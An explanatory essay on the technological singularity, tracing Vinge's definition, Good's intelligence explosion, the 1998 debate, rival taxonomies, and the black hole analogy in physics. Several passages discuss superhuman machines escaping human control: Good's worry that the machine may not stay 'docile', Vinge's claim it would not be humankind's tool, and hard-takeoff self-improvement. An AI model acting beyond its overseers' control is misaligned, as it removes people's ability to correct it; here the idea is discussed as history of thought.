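# The technological singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence

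## What the term means and how Vernor Vinge introduced it

The technological singularity is the use of technology to create minds smarter than human ones. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, named it in the early 1980s. He held that it would make the future harder to foresee than any earlier invention had. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined it as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". Sandberg (2009) quotes this definition from the institute's website in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and the same words open *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blog's reprint of the institute's introductory essay.

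A smarter-than-human mind, in this usage, exceeds the best human minds in general intellectual ability. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. The mind could be created in any way, and *What is the Singularity?* lists artificial intelligence, direct links between brains and computers, biological augmentation, genetic engineering, and brain scans detailed enough for a computer to emulate the scanned brain. One such mind would be enough for a singularity. It need not think a million times faster than people or improve itself, although the essay treats both as likely.

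The creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has its own name because it would change the source of new ideas. Human brains have produced all technology so far. The printing press spread ideas faster, but it did not make the people who came up with new ones more intelligent.

The definition requires only that smarter-than-human intelligence be created. It doesn't specify when or how fast this happens, whether it goes well or badly, or whether the intelligence is a machine, and it doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. People add all of these ideas to the term, and newspapers often use "the singularity" to mean something else, such as technology that keeps accelerating or machines that redesign themselves. Some of this confusion goes back to Vinge's own texts.

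### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The word "singularity" was applied to technological progress before it referred to the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam described this in one sentence of his own, so nobody can tell how much von Neumann meant by it. The sentence doesn't mention minds better than human ones. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, concluded that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress", meaning more and faster progress of the kind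 that people make.

Vinge returned to the point in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts in its *Singularity* entry. He granted that both accounts end in a situation nobody can know in advance, but he said the cause was different. For him, the cause was technology making something smarter than a person. The cause matters because if change is merely too fast and too great in quantity, people can ask for it to slow down or assign more analysts to study it. Those remedies would do much less against a mind that out-thinks the analysts.

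The British statistician I. J. Good described smarter-than-human intelligence without using the word "singularity". In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would surpass people at it and could design a better machine than itself. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

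The forecast failed, but the argument doesn't depend on the date. It does depend on how strong the feedback loop between better designers and better designs turns out to be. Vinge thought that Good had described this runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Such a machine, he wrote, would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. This seems a little unfair to Good, who included his remark about docility because he saw that control might fail. But Vinge did shift the emphasis from what the machine could do for the people who built it to what would become of a world in which those people were no longer the most intelligent beings.

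### A story nobody could write

Vinge first met the problem as an author. In March 1966 *Analog* printed "Bookworm, Run!", which he recalled in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge* as the first science-fiction story he wrote that sold. Its hero is a chimpanzee that experimenters raise to human-level intelligence. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, describes the chimpanzee as the first experimental subject of intelligence amplification, which means raising the ability of an existing mind instead of building a new one. The obvious sequel is about the first human to get the same treatment. By Vinge's account, *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, turned such a story down and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

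Campbell's objection concerns the abilities an author needs to write a character. A timid author can write a brave character, because describing courage doesn't require having it. But to show a character solving a problem that no one alive has been able to solve, the author has to put the solution on the page, and an author who could do that would have solved the problem. The author can spend a month on a retort that the character delivers in a second, look things up, and rig the plot so that the character's guesses come true. These tricks imitate a human mind with more time and better luck, but they can't produce a thought better than the best one the author is able to have. The author can still report that the character had such a thought, but the reader has to accept this without seeing it.

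The chimpanzee avoids this problem because it rises to a level of intelligence the author knows from experience. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry lists other solutions. Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* and Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* both use characters who start with mental disabilities. Greg Bear's *Blood Music* gives part of the story to people who are immune to the transformation. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the crucial years in suspended time and return to an Earth from which humanity has apparently moved on to something else. Vinge later invented a galaxy with regions where superhuman intelligence is impossible, so that he could keep writing adventures about recognisable people. He told Lightspeed that this was a "magical assumption" he made to escape the limits the singularity puts on his work as a writer.

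Novelists had reason to notice the singularity before economists or planners did. A planner can stop a projection after twenty years or give only a growth rate, but "hard" science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science, needs particular people doing particular things in a world that technology has changed. Vinge wrote that its writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". He said they could once place godlike beings millions of years ahead, but their own careful extrapolations began to put those beings only a few decades away. Stories about galactic empires had once seemed to require more-than-human beings, and now even stories set in the solar system did.

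In his first column on the subject, in 1983, Vinge wrote that an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

The novelist's trouble is weaker evidence about the real future than it may seem. A novel has to satisfy a reader as well as an author, and a scene that the author got right could still fail because nobody could follow it. Vinge allowed for this when Lightspeed asked him for the best fictional treatment. He named Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, which runs from the 2010s to the 2070s, and recalled that in the part set in the last of those decades, Stross no longer seriously claimed to be describing what such a world would be like. Vinge suspected that by then matters would have passed beyond what either a present-day writer or a present-day reader could understand. A forecaster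 also needs much less than a novelist. Someone can predict whether a rocket will reach orbit without following the engineers' train of thought. Campbell's refusal establishes the narrower point that people cannot write out, step by step, reasoning that is better than their own.

### The name, 1982 and 1983

Vinge first used the term at the 1982 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, on a panel with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. He told Lightspeed that he had said human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, and that what came after superhuman intelligence would be fundamentally unintelligible. Earlier inventions also had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them once they arrived. As he spoke, it occurred to him that the situation was a little like a black hole, from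 which an outside observer can get only a few kinds of information. He did not claim to have originated the idea of superhuman machines, which dated back to at least the 1950s, but thought he had contributed the name.

Vinge's recollections of the panel differ slightly. In the *Locus* interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he describes the trigger as human-*equivalent* intelligence, with great differences following very soon after because the creative impetus would no longer come from us. The two versions are consistent if, as Vinge assumed, anybody who can build a mind as good as a human one will soon build a better one. Anyone who doubts that step has to choose between the versions, and Vinge's later writing makes clear that the superhuman mind is the one that matters.

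In *Singularity*, a message to an internet mailing list, Vinge (1998) recalled that an audience member, on hearing about the version of the singularity in which people and their machines together form a greater mind, said he figured it had happened centuries ago.

Vinge introduced the idea in print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He lists it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has found no earlier use of the term in this sense. In the column, he predicts that humans will soon create intelligences greater than their own. When that happens, he writes, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", and the world will pass "far beyond our understanding". He states this consequence without qualification, though he would put it more mildly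 fifteen years later.

The term's meaning began to shift almost immediately. The same dictionary quotes a line from Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* published in 1989. The line credits the singularity to Vinge and describes it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up overwhelms people. That description is much closer to von Neumann's remark than to Vinge's column, and it doesn't mention smarter-than-human intelligence.

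### The 1993 essay and its four routes

Vinge gave his fullest statement of the idea ten years after the column, in "The Coming Technological Singularity". He presented the essay at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. NASA included it in its technical reports, and *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter. Most later discussion, whether supportive or critical, starts from this essay.

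Vinge gives four routes by which science might arrive at a superhuman mind:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with the people who use it, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer becomes so close that one may reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

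Vinge counted the number of routes as a reason for confidence that the event would occur. That is sensible if the routes can fail separately, but they are only partly independent. Vinge himself noted that all but the biological one depend on better computer hardware, and his forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. He also conceded that "we might never see a Singularity" if Roger Penrose or John Searle was right, who had argued in different ways that no computer program could amount to a mind. This concession doesn't quite fit his list, because their arguments concern minds made out of programs. A biologist who improves a brain, or an engineer who gives a working brain better tools, starts with an existing mind, and neither Penrose nor Searle gives a reason why that should fail.

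Vinge leaned towards these human-centred routes. He called work on interfaces and networks intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely an easier route than artificial intelligence because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed entering mixed teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, writing programs that take guidance from their users as well as advising them, and building local networks that make a group of people more effective than its individual members. He had hoped to find a clearly safer path but admitted that he had not. One of his informal readers had pointed out that amplifying a few individuals would produce "a rather sinister elite".

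Vinge's list of routes to smarter-than-human intelligence changed over the years, but his definition did not. By 2005 he had added fine-grained distributed systems, the many small networked processors inside ordinary objects. In his interview with Lightspeed, he called the result "Digital Gaia" and found it the most alien of the possibilities, because reality itself would in effect wake up.

All the routes lead to superhuman intelligence. In a parenthesis after the von Neumann quotation, Vinge wrote that for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He took this idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) predicted an end of progress in the midst of plenty. Vinge noted that Stent himself had said the development of transhuman intelligence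 would be enough to upset this forecast.

Vinge therefore had a test for distinguishing the singularity from mere abundance, and in 1998 he applied it to nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods atom by atom. If nanotechnology worked as its advocates hope but nobody built a superior mind, people could make nearly anything. Vinge agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that this would not be a singularity. The tools and design problems would grow too complex for human designers to keep up, and progress as a whole would level off into Stent's golden age.

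The essay does not use this definition consistently. Some pages after the parenthesis, Vinge imagines a future in which hardware gets very powerful but nothing ever wakes up, and there he writes of "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". An intellectual runaway is different from the creation of a superhuman mind, because someone might build one such mind and find that the next takes another century. The abstract leads with superhuman intelligence, but the body of the essay opens with the acceleration of technological progress and only then turns to minds as its cause. These passages support Sandberg's remark that even the text that made the term famous uses it in several meanings.

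### The restatement of 1998

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson found that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they seldom examined any one part of it. He invited 34 people, including Good and Stent, to comment on the concept in writing. Thirteen did, though not Good or Stent, and Vinge replied to each, which gave him a chance to clarify the concept. Two weeks of open debate followed in September on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology met.

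Vinge complained in his message to that list that discussions of his work tended to drift to topics quite different from what he had written about. He summarized his position in two points. The creation of superhuman intelligence appears to be "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years, and once such minds exist, progress would take forms "qualitatively less understandable" than anything people have seen before.

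Both points are more modest than the 1983 column. Vinge wrote "plausible" and did not mean certain. The same message ends by ranking scenarios from most to least probable, which he called a foolish thing to offer, and the second is a future with no singularity because programmers never learn to manage complexity. He also said only that progress would be *less* understandable than before, and different in quality, so people might still understand some of it. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he said he had no conclusive argument for it and had come to see more in the other side's case. He thought the milder claim was "still very credible".

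Vinge deliberately left speed out of the two points. In his 1998 message, he sorted the possibilities into no singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff", and he explained these terms in the 2005 talk. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may disagree afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might be over in less than a hundred hours. Either would count as a singularity, but much of the writing about the singularity, for and against, assumes that a hard takeoff is part of the meaning.

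The restatement also separates the event from its consequence. Whether anyone will create such a mind is a different question from how well people could foresee or follow what came next, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

### What else people call the singularity

In 2009 Sandberg collected nine meanings of the term from the literature. The table lists them in his order, with the people he names. The last column shows the result of applying Vinge's test to each meaning.

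| Meaning | Whom Sandberg names | Does it require a smarter-than-human mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | No |
| Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the making of better tools | Flake | No |
| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | Yes, and nothing more |
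| Prediction horizon: the future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge | No; rapid change alone could do it |
| Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Heylighen | Only in some versions |
| Complexity disaster: growing interconnection ends in a crisis | Sornette, West | No |
| Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | Extropian FAQ, Modis | No |
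| Infinite progress in finite time | Few, if any | No |

Sandberg lists Vinge under the prediction horizon and the Singularity Institute under the emergence of superintelligence, but Vinge regarded the second as the cause of the first. Sandberg's choice is understandable, given how much of the 1983 column concerns the point beyond which writers could not foresee the future. But a prediction horizon that arose from rapid change alone would be von Neumann's singularity, and Vinge said more than once that he meant something else.

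Outsiders most often meet the term in Kurzweil's sense. Kurzweil, an American inventor, argues from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, and Sandberg sets out the steps. Each stage of an evolutionary process yields more capable methods, which people or organisms use to create the next stage, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. As a process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, which adds a second level of growth. Any particular approach, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and then a different approach continues the exponential growth. Kurzweil treats biological evolution and technology as successive parts of a single such process.

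His definition also involves smarter minds. According to a 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, he reserves the word for the date at which computer-based intelligence significantly exceeds all human brainpower combined, and he says earlier advances don't count. His threshold is therefore a total, read off a curve, while the Singularity Institute's is a single mind. A machine clearly better than the best human thinkers would meet the institute's definition as soon as it was switched on, however small its share of the world's thinking.

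In his contribution to the 1998 exchange, Bostrom gave the clearest division of the three claims people make when they use the word. Sandberg credits him with noting the three main groupings first. *Superintelligence* is the claim that minds better than human ones will exist. *Verticality* is the claim that technological progress will at some point become so extremely fast that its graph looks like a wall. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom stressed how strong this last claim is, since it means that such knowledge is impossible, not just that nobody has it yet.

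Bostrom thought that Vinge accepted the claims of superintelligence, verticality and unpredictability, but he could not tell whether all three were part of the definition of the singularity. He asked what we should say if superintelligence and verticality turned out to be true and unpredictability false.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a machine in March that reasons better than any human, and by December new technologies are arriving every week. Suppose also that in January an economist had written down most of what the machine would build and why. This is a singularity if the term means only the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, though Vinge would then have been wrong that unpredictability follows from it. If unpredictability is part of the definition, no singularity has occurred. Bostrom called the question purely verbal, but worth clearing up so that people do not talk past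 each other.

If unpredictability is part of the definition, nobody can ever show that the singularity is predictable, because a future that somebody managed to predict would not qualify. Vinge's most interesting claim then becomes true by definition. Under the institute's wording, it remains a claim about the world that people can test and dispute. Bostrom doubted unpredictability even on the assumption that the other two claims held, and he regretted that some people had made it a defining feature, because it tended to stop them thinking. Vinge himself was willing to separate verticality from the definition, calling it "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

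In his essay "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, divided the subject differently. He wanted each school to have a premise and a conclusion rather than just a definition, and he dismissed the inflexion-point meaning because he thought nothing follows from it. He gave each school a moderate core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, Accelerating Change, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky calls the Event Horizon, is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind from one full of better gadgets. Its strong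 claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a smarter mind would do takes a mind at least as smart. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself, is that smarter minds create still smarter ones in a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction.

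Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what computers will be like in 2099. That prediction contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which holds that nobody can forecast what such minds will do. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, which holds that progress would outpace the old curve once faster minds were doing the research. An author who takes an exact date from Kurzweil and an unpredictable future from Vinge is relying on premises that cannot all be true.

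Yudkowsky's schools and Bostrom's claims partly overlap. Accelerating Change and the Intelligence Explosion are rival explanations of how Bostrom's verticality might come about, while the Event Horizon includes both superintelligence and unpredictability. Yudkowsky also attributed the strong Event Horizon claim to Vinge without qualification. That fits Vinge's 1983 column, but in his 1998 restatement Vinge claimed much less and treated the absolute version as an intuition he could not prove.

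In academic philosophy, the word's meaning has moved closer to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of the idea, examines what he calls the singularity hypothesis, which holds that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, that their intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate, and that they will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. Proponents have also had to separate the idea from other claims associated with it. Muehlhauser (2012) began his argument for taking the intelligence explosion seriously by listing things he was not assuming, including that Moore's law would continue and that technological trends are exponential. Yudkowsky, whose institute had the word in its name, eventually advised readers to forget it because it had picked up so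 many unwanted connotations.

Engineers might build one machine that is somewhat better than the best human thinkers in every field, and then neither they nor the machine might find a way to build a better one for fifty years. This would refute Thorstad's hypothesis. On Kurzweil's view, whether the singularity had happened would depend on how the machine compared with all human brains combined. On the institute's definition, it would have happened when the machine was built, and people would since have been living with the difficulty Vinge described, of sharing a world with something that thinks better than they do.

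## The comparison with the centre of a black hole

Vinge took the word "singularity" from physics, and physicists had taken it from mathematics. A mathematical singularity is a point at which a function or an equation stops behaving as it does everywhere nearby. The usual example is 1/x. Its value is 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and it exceeds any given number if x is close enough to zero. Division by zero is undefined, so 1/x has no value at zero, although people often say that it "is infinite" there.

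An equation can have a singularity where nothing infinite happens in the world. Suppose someone pushes a child's swing in a steady rhythm. In a simple model without friction, the width of the swing's arc is proportional to 1/|f₀² − f²|, where f is the frequency of the pushes and f₀ is the frequency at which the swing moves on its own. As the two frequencies approach each other, the predicted arc grows without limit. A real swing's arc stays finite because the air and the pivot resist the motion. Adding a term for that resistance to the model gives a wide but finite arc.

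Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, put this objection to Vinge in the 1998 exchange. He wrote that a simple resistive term can make any singularity non-singular, and that there is always such a term. Vinge answered that he would be interested to see how the resistance appeared, and that some barriers thought immutable may be misconceptions. He also agreed that his own singularity did not imply that anything became infinite.

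### The horizon and the centre

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild found the solution of its equations for the space around a spherical mass that doesn't rotate. If the mass M is compact enough, it forms a black hole, with an event horizon at the radius

r_s = 2GM/c²

where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Nothing that crosses this boundary can come back out, and no light or other signal from inside reaches an observer outside. For the Sun's mass, r_s is about 3 km. The Sun itself has a radius of about 700,000 km, so it has no horizon.

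Schwarzschild's solution, as textbooks usually write it, involves a division by zero in two places, at r = r_s and at r = 0. Either could be an effect of the coordinates. Longitude has no value at the North Pole, for example, though a walker finds nothing strange about the ice there. Physicists therefore calculate a measure of curvature that comes out the same in any coordinates. For this black hole, one such measure, the Kretschmann scalar, is

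K = 48G²M²/(c⁴r⁶)

Since r_s² equals 4G²M²/c⁴, K can also be written as 12r_s²/r⁶. At the horizon, where r equals r_s, K is 12/r_s⁴, which is finite. K rises by a factor of 64 each time r halves, so it grows without limit as r approaches zero. A change of coordinates can remove the singularity at the horizon but not the one at the centre.

A person falling into a black hole would feel a tidal force, a difference in gravitational pull between one end of the body and the other. Curvature determines this force, as Weatherall (2022) notes in *Where Does General Relativity Break Down?* For someone two metres tall who falls feet first, the difference at the horizon is c² × 2 m/r_s², where r_s is the horizon's radius. If the black hole has the Sun's mass, that is about two billion times the Earth's gravity, and the person would die long before reaching the horizon. If it has four million times the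 Sun's mass, the difference is about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, and the person might not notice crossing the horizon.

*Space-like Singularities of General Relativity* (Ashtekar, del Río and Schneider, 2022) describes the Schwarzschild singularity, at the centre of the black hole, as space-like, meaning that it resembles a moment more than a place. Once inside the horizon, a traveller can no more avoid it than people outside can avoid tomorrow. In the large black hole above, it is at most about a minute away. This suits Vinge's comparison better than the popular picture of a point in the middle of a hole, because his singularity also lies ahead in time.

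### Penrose's theorem and the failure of a theory

In 1965 Roger Penrose proved that a collapsing star can form a singularity even if it isn't perfectly symmetrical. Earlier work had left this open, because Schwarzschild's solution is perfectly symmetrical and so was the collapsing star that J. Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder studied in 1939. The infinity in their model might have appeared just because all the matter fell towards exactly the same point.

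If a closed surface flashed all over at once, the light travelling inwards would normally form a shrinking front and the light travelling outwards a growing one. If gravity is strong enough, both fronts shrink, and Penrose called such a surface trapped. A slightly dented trapped surface is still trapped, as *Of Light and Shadows* (2020) points out, so the result survives small irregularities.

Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, sets out the theorem. It has three assumptions:

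- A trapped surface exists.
- Matter never makes gravity push light rays apart.
- Space is unbounded in a certain technical sense, and its state at one time determines everything before and after.

Penrose proved that in any such model at least one light ray follows a path that ends after a finite length and cannot be extended. The proof uses the rate θ at which neighbouring rays spread out, which is negative when they converge. On the first two assumptions, θ changes along each ray at a rate of −θ²/2 or less, so if it starts at a negative value θ₀, it falls to minus infinity within a length of 2/|θ₀|. This infinity means only that the rays cross, as they do at the focus of a lens. But if every ray lasted long enough to reach its crossing point, the region the flash could affect would have a closed, finite boundary. The third assumption rules out such a boundary, so at least one ray must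 end before its crossing point.

The theorem doesn't establish that curvature becomes infinite, or anything else about what happens where the ray ends. According to *Light Rays, Singularities, and All That* (2019), physicists call it a singularity theorem because they presume that the ray usually stops for the same reason as in Schwarzschild's solution. *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* (2014) describes it as the first genuinely new result in general relativity after Einstein. Penrose received a share of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for the theorem.

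Romero concludes that singularities are features of certain models, which leave part of spacetime undescribed, and not objects in the world. Most physicists also regard the infinity at the centre as a failure of the theory, and Crowther and De Haro (2021), in *Four Attitudes Towards Singularities*, give a good reason why. Einstein's equations may be only the leading part of a longer and more exact set. The missing terms would contain the square and higher powers of the curvature, multiplied by powers of a tiny length ℓ that belongs to a deeper theory. Where curvature is small, leaving them out makes no noticeable difference. Near the centre, where curvature is large, they would become larger than Einstein's terms, and his equations would no longer be a good approximation.

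One can estimate where this happens by multiplying ℓ² by the square root of K. Here ℓ can be taken as the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, at which many physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to matter. For a black hole of the Sun's mass, the product is about 10⁻⁷⁶ at the horizon. It reaches 1 at a radius of about 10⁻²² metres, far smaller than a proton but not zero. On this estimate, general relativity becomes unreliable before any quantity becomes infinite, and the infinity comes from using the equations where they no longer apply.

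This reading is dominant but not unanimous. Crowther and De Haro found four attitudes among physicists. Some want to remove singularities without quantum theory, some expect a quantum theory of gravity to remove them, some see reasons to keep them, and some consider them unimportant. Newton's law of gravity gives some support to the view that they are unimportant. It also breaks down when the distance between two bodies is zero, but *Geometry, pregeometry and beyond* observes that this defect played no part in the invention of relativity or quantum theory. An infinity shows that something is wrong with a theory where the infinity occurs, but it may give physicists little idea of what should replace the theory.

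### What Vinge meant by the comparison

In his 1983 column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge called the coming transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He compared it to the centre, but "impenetrable" suggests a barrier to sight. The lack of information that had first reminded him of a black hole in 1982 is a property of the event horizon rather than the centre.

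Vinge explained the term most clearly in 1998, in his reply to the writer Damien Broderick. He had in mind the use of "singularity" in general relativity, and the underlying mathematical idea of a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. He again denied that anything would become infinite. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, complained that the word's mathematical connotations encouraged apocalyptic thinking and proposed "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked the suggestion, although he noticed its religious associations. He conceded that his own term's greatest weakness was probably that it suggested infinity.

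The comparison has four parts:

| Part | Black hole | Technological singularity |
|---|---|---|
| The theory | General relativity | Forecasts that assume people will go on doing the inventing |
| Where it fails | Close to the centre, where curvature is extreme | The period after someone creates a smarter-than-human mind |
| The observer | Anyone who calculates with general relativity | A forecaster with ordinary human abilities |
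| What would replace it | A quantum theory of gravity, still unfinished | An account of what smarter minds do, which nobody has |

The last row is the most important for Vinge's argument. Physicists who expect general relativity to fail also expect to find a better theory and to understand it. Ashtekar and colleagues already argue that singularities are less severe when quantum effects on geometry are included. If the comparison holds, the failure of present forecasting methods is a reason to look for better ones and doesn't show that the period afterwards is unknowable. Vinge's 1998 explanation therefore supports the mild form of his unknowability claim, that people can know less than before. The strong form requires that humans couldn't understand the better description, and the comparison with black holes gives no reason to think so.

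### A broken model and a blocked view

A black hole's singularity and its event horizon limit knowledge in different ways, though popular accounts often treat them as the same thing. Even a physicist at the singularity could not use general relativity to work out what happens there. The theory still works at the horizon, and an outside observer can use it to calculate what happens to a traveller just after crossing, but can never receive a report of it.

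Physicists can also conceive of a singularity without a horizon, or a horizon without a singularity. Joshi (2010), in *Spacetime Singularities and Cosmic Censorship*, explains that the singularity theorems leave open whether a horizon covers the singularity or distant observers can see it. The idea that a horizon always covers it is a separate conjecture, called weak cosmic censorship. Crowther and De Haro stress that hiding a singularity only protects people outside from its unpredictable effects and doesn't repair general relativity.

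If only the view is blocked, an observer can learn what lies beyond by going there. In technology, this would mean that people in 2100 could look around and understand what people in 2000 could not foresee, as has happened with many past inventions. If the model itself has failed, going there doesn't help, because people would see what was happening but couldn't explain it with the ideas they had. Vinge meant this second kind of failure, since he contrasted superhuman intelligence with inventions that people could understand once they arrived. The phrase "prediction horizon" covers only the loss of foresight, which Vinge told Broderick was part of what he wanted "singularity" to convey.

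### The dispute over "horizon"

Several participants in the 1998 debate preferred a term that referred to the observer. Alexander Chislenko proposed "Concept Horizon", because it implies that somebody is looking, that people may reach it at many different points, and that it keeps moving. He thought most people were already unable to follow the development of civilisation.

The mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include a bolder version from Michael Lorrey, dated 16 September. Lorrey argued that the singularity is the limit of a person's vision of the future, not a destination. As people approach a development that now seems incomprehensible, technology will raise their intelligence, letting them see further. They will always consider themselves human and place the superhuman somewhere ahead. He concluded that the singularity is always in the future and nobody will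 ever reach it. He added that the civilisation growing up around the internet was already incomprehensible to some people then alive.

Lorrey's horizon is the ordinary kind, which moves away as a walker approaches. The event horizon of a black hole doesn't retreat from a traveller, who can cross it at a definite time. Lorrey's argument also requires the observer's intelligence to keep pace. For someone who declines the improvements or can't afford them, the limit of understanding stays where it is while other minds pass beyond it. And if the technological singularity is the creation of a smarter-than-human mind, people can reach it, because building such a mind is a definite event.

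Vinge answered on 19 September. He accepted that a person who became greater than human would be more correct to see the singularity as a horizon, but he gave two reasons for keeping the word "singularity". The first was that "horizon" sounded to him like past technological horizons, to which flexible human minds had adapted, whereas this change would probably be as great as the difference between a person and a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish.

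His second reason was that a traveller who approaches a horizon remains the same traveller. Vinge doubted that this would hold if the change were large or fast enough. He thought the change from a four-cell embryo to a child was too great for the word "horizon" to describe, even if one might call it enhancement. He also imagined distributed computer systems in which some of the constantly changing processes had human ability or more. It might be hard to say which "self" had persisted in such a system, and so hard to describe the process as "us" moving on to better things. He did think "horizon" had the advantage of implying continuing change.

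This second reason shows how much the choice of word depends on who the observer is. Lorrey imagined people who improve and look back at where they were, while Vinge doubted that the one looking back would be the same person. For people who remain as they are, neither consideration matters much, so the argument depends on Vinge's first reason.

### Altman's event horizon

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the black hole comparison back into public discussion in June 2025. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, so by his own account nobody had built it yet. The order of his metaphor is at least right, since a traveller crosses the horizon before reaching the centre. He also wrote that events so far were "much less weird" than one might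 expect, which fits a horizon that a traveller can cross without noticing.

Fortune (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but Altman's essay doesn't define it that way. He described researchers using AI tools to build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from a system that updates its own code without human help. The phrase is more naturally read as meaning a point of no return. That would be a strong claim about politics and business as well as technology. Nothing in a society corresponds to the geometry that prevents a traveller inside a black hole from turning round, since governments can ban research and companies can run out of money.

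Altman did not treat the horizon as a limit on foresight either. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots able to do tasks in the real world in 2027, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Later in the essay he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along a curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is a fair description of exponential growth, which looks much the same from any point on the curve relative to the level already reached. But such a smooth curve has no singular point. Altman used "singularity" for a gradual change that people get used to, although Vinge had chosen the word for a place where the smooth description fails.

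### Where the comparison fails

Physicists learned from general relativity itself that its description of a collapsing star comes to an end at the centre. Romero considers it a peculiarity of general relativity that the theory limits its own predictive range, which happens because it describes the spacetime in which everything else happens.

Forecasts of society contain no such warning. An analyst can extend Moore's law to 2050, 2099 or 2200 and get a larger but still finite number each time. Some growth equations do reach infinity at a definite date, but Vinge's claim doesn't rest on them. He believed that the trend would stop being a guide because the human designers who had produced it would no longer be in charge of it. This is a sensible reason to distrust the extrapolation, but it comes from outside the calculation. People can dispute it, whereas anyone who grants Penrose's assumptions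 has to accept his conclusion.

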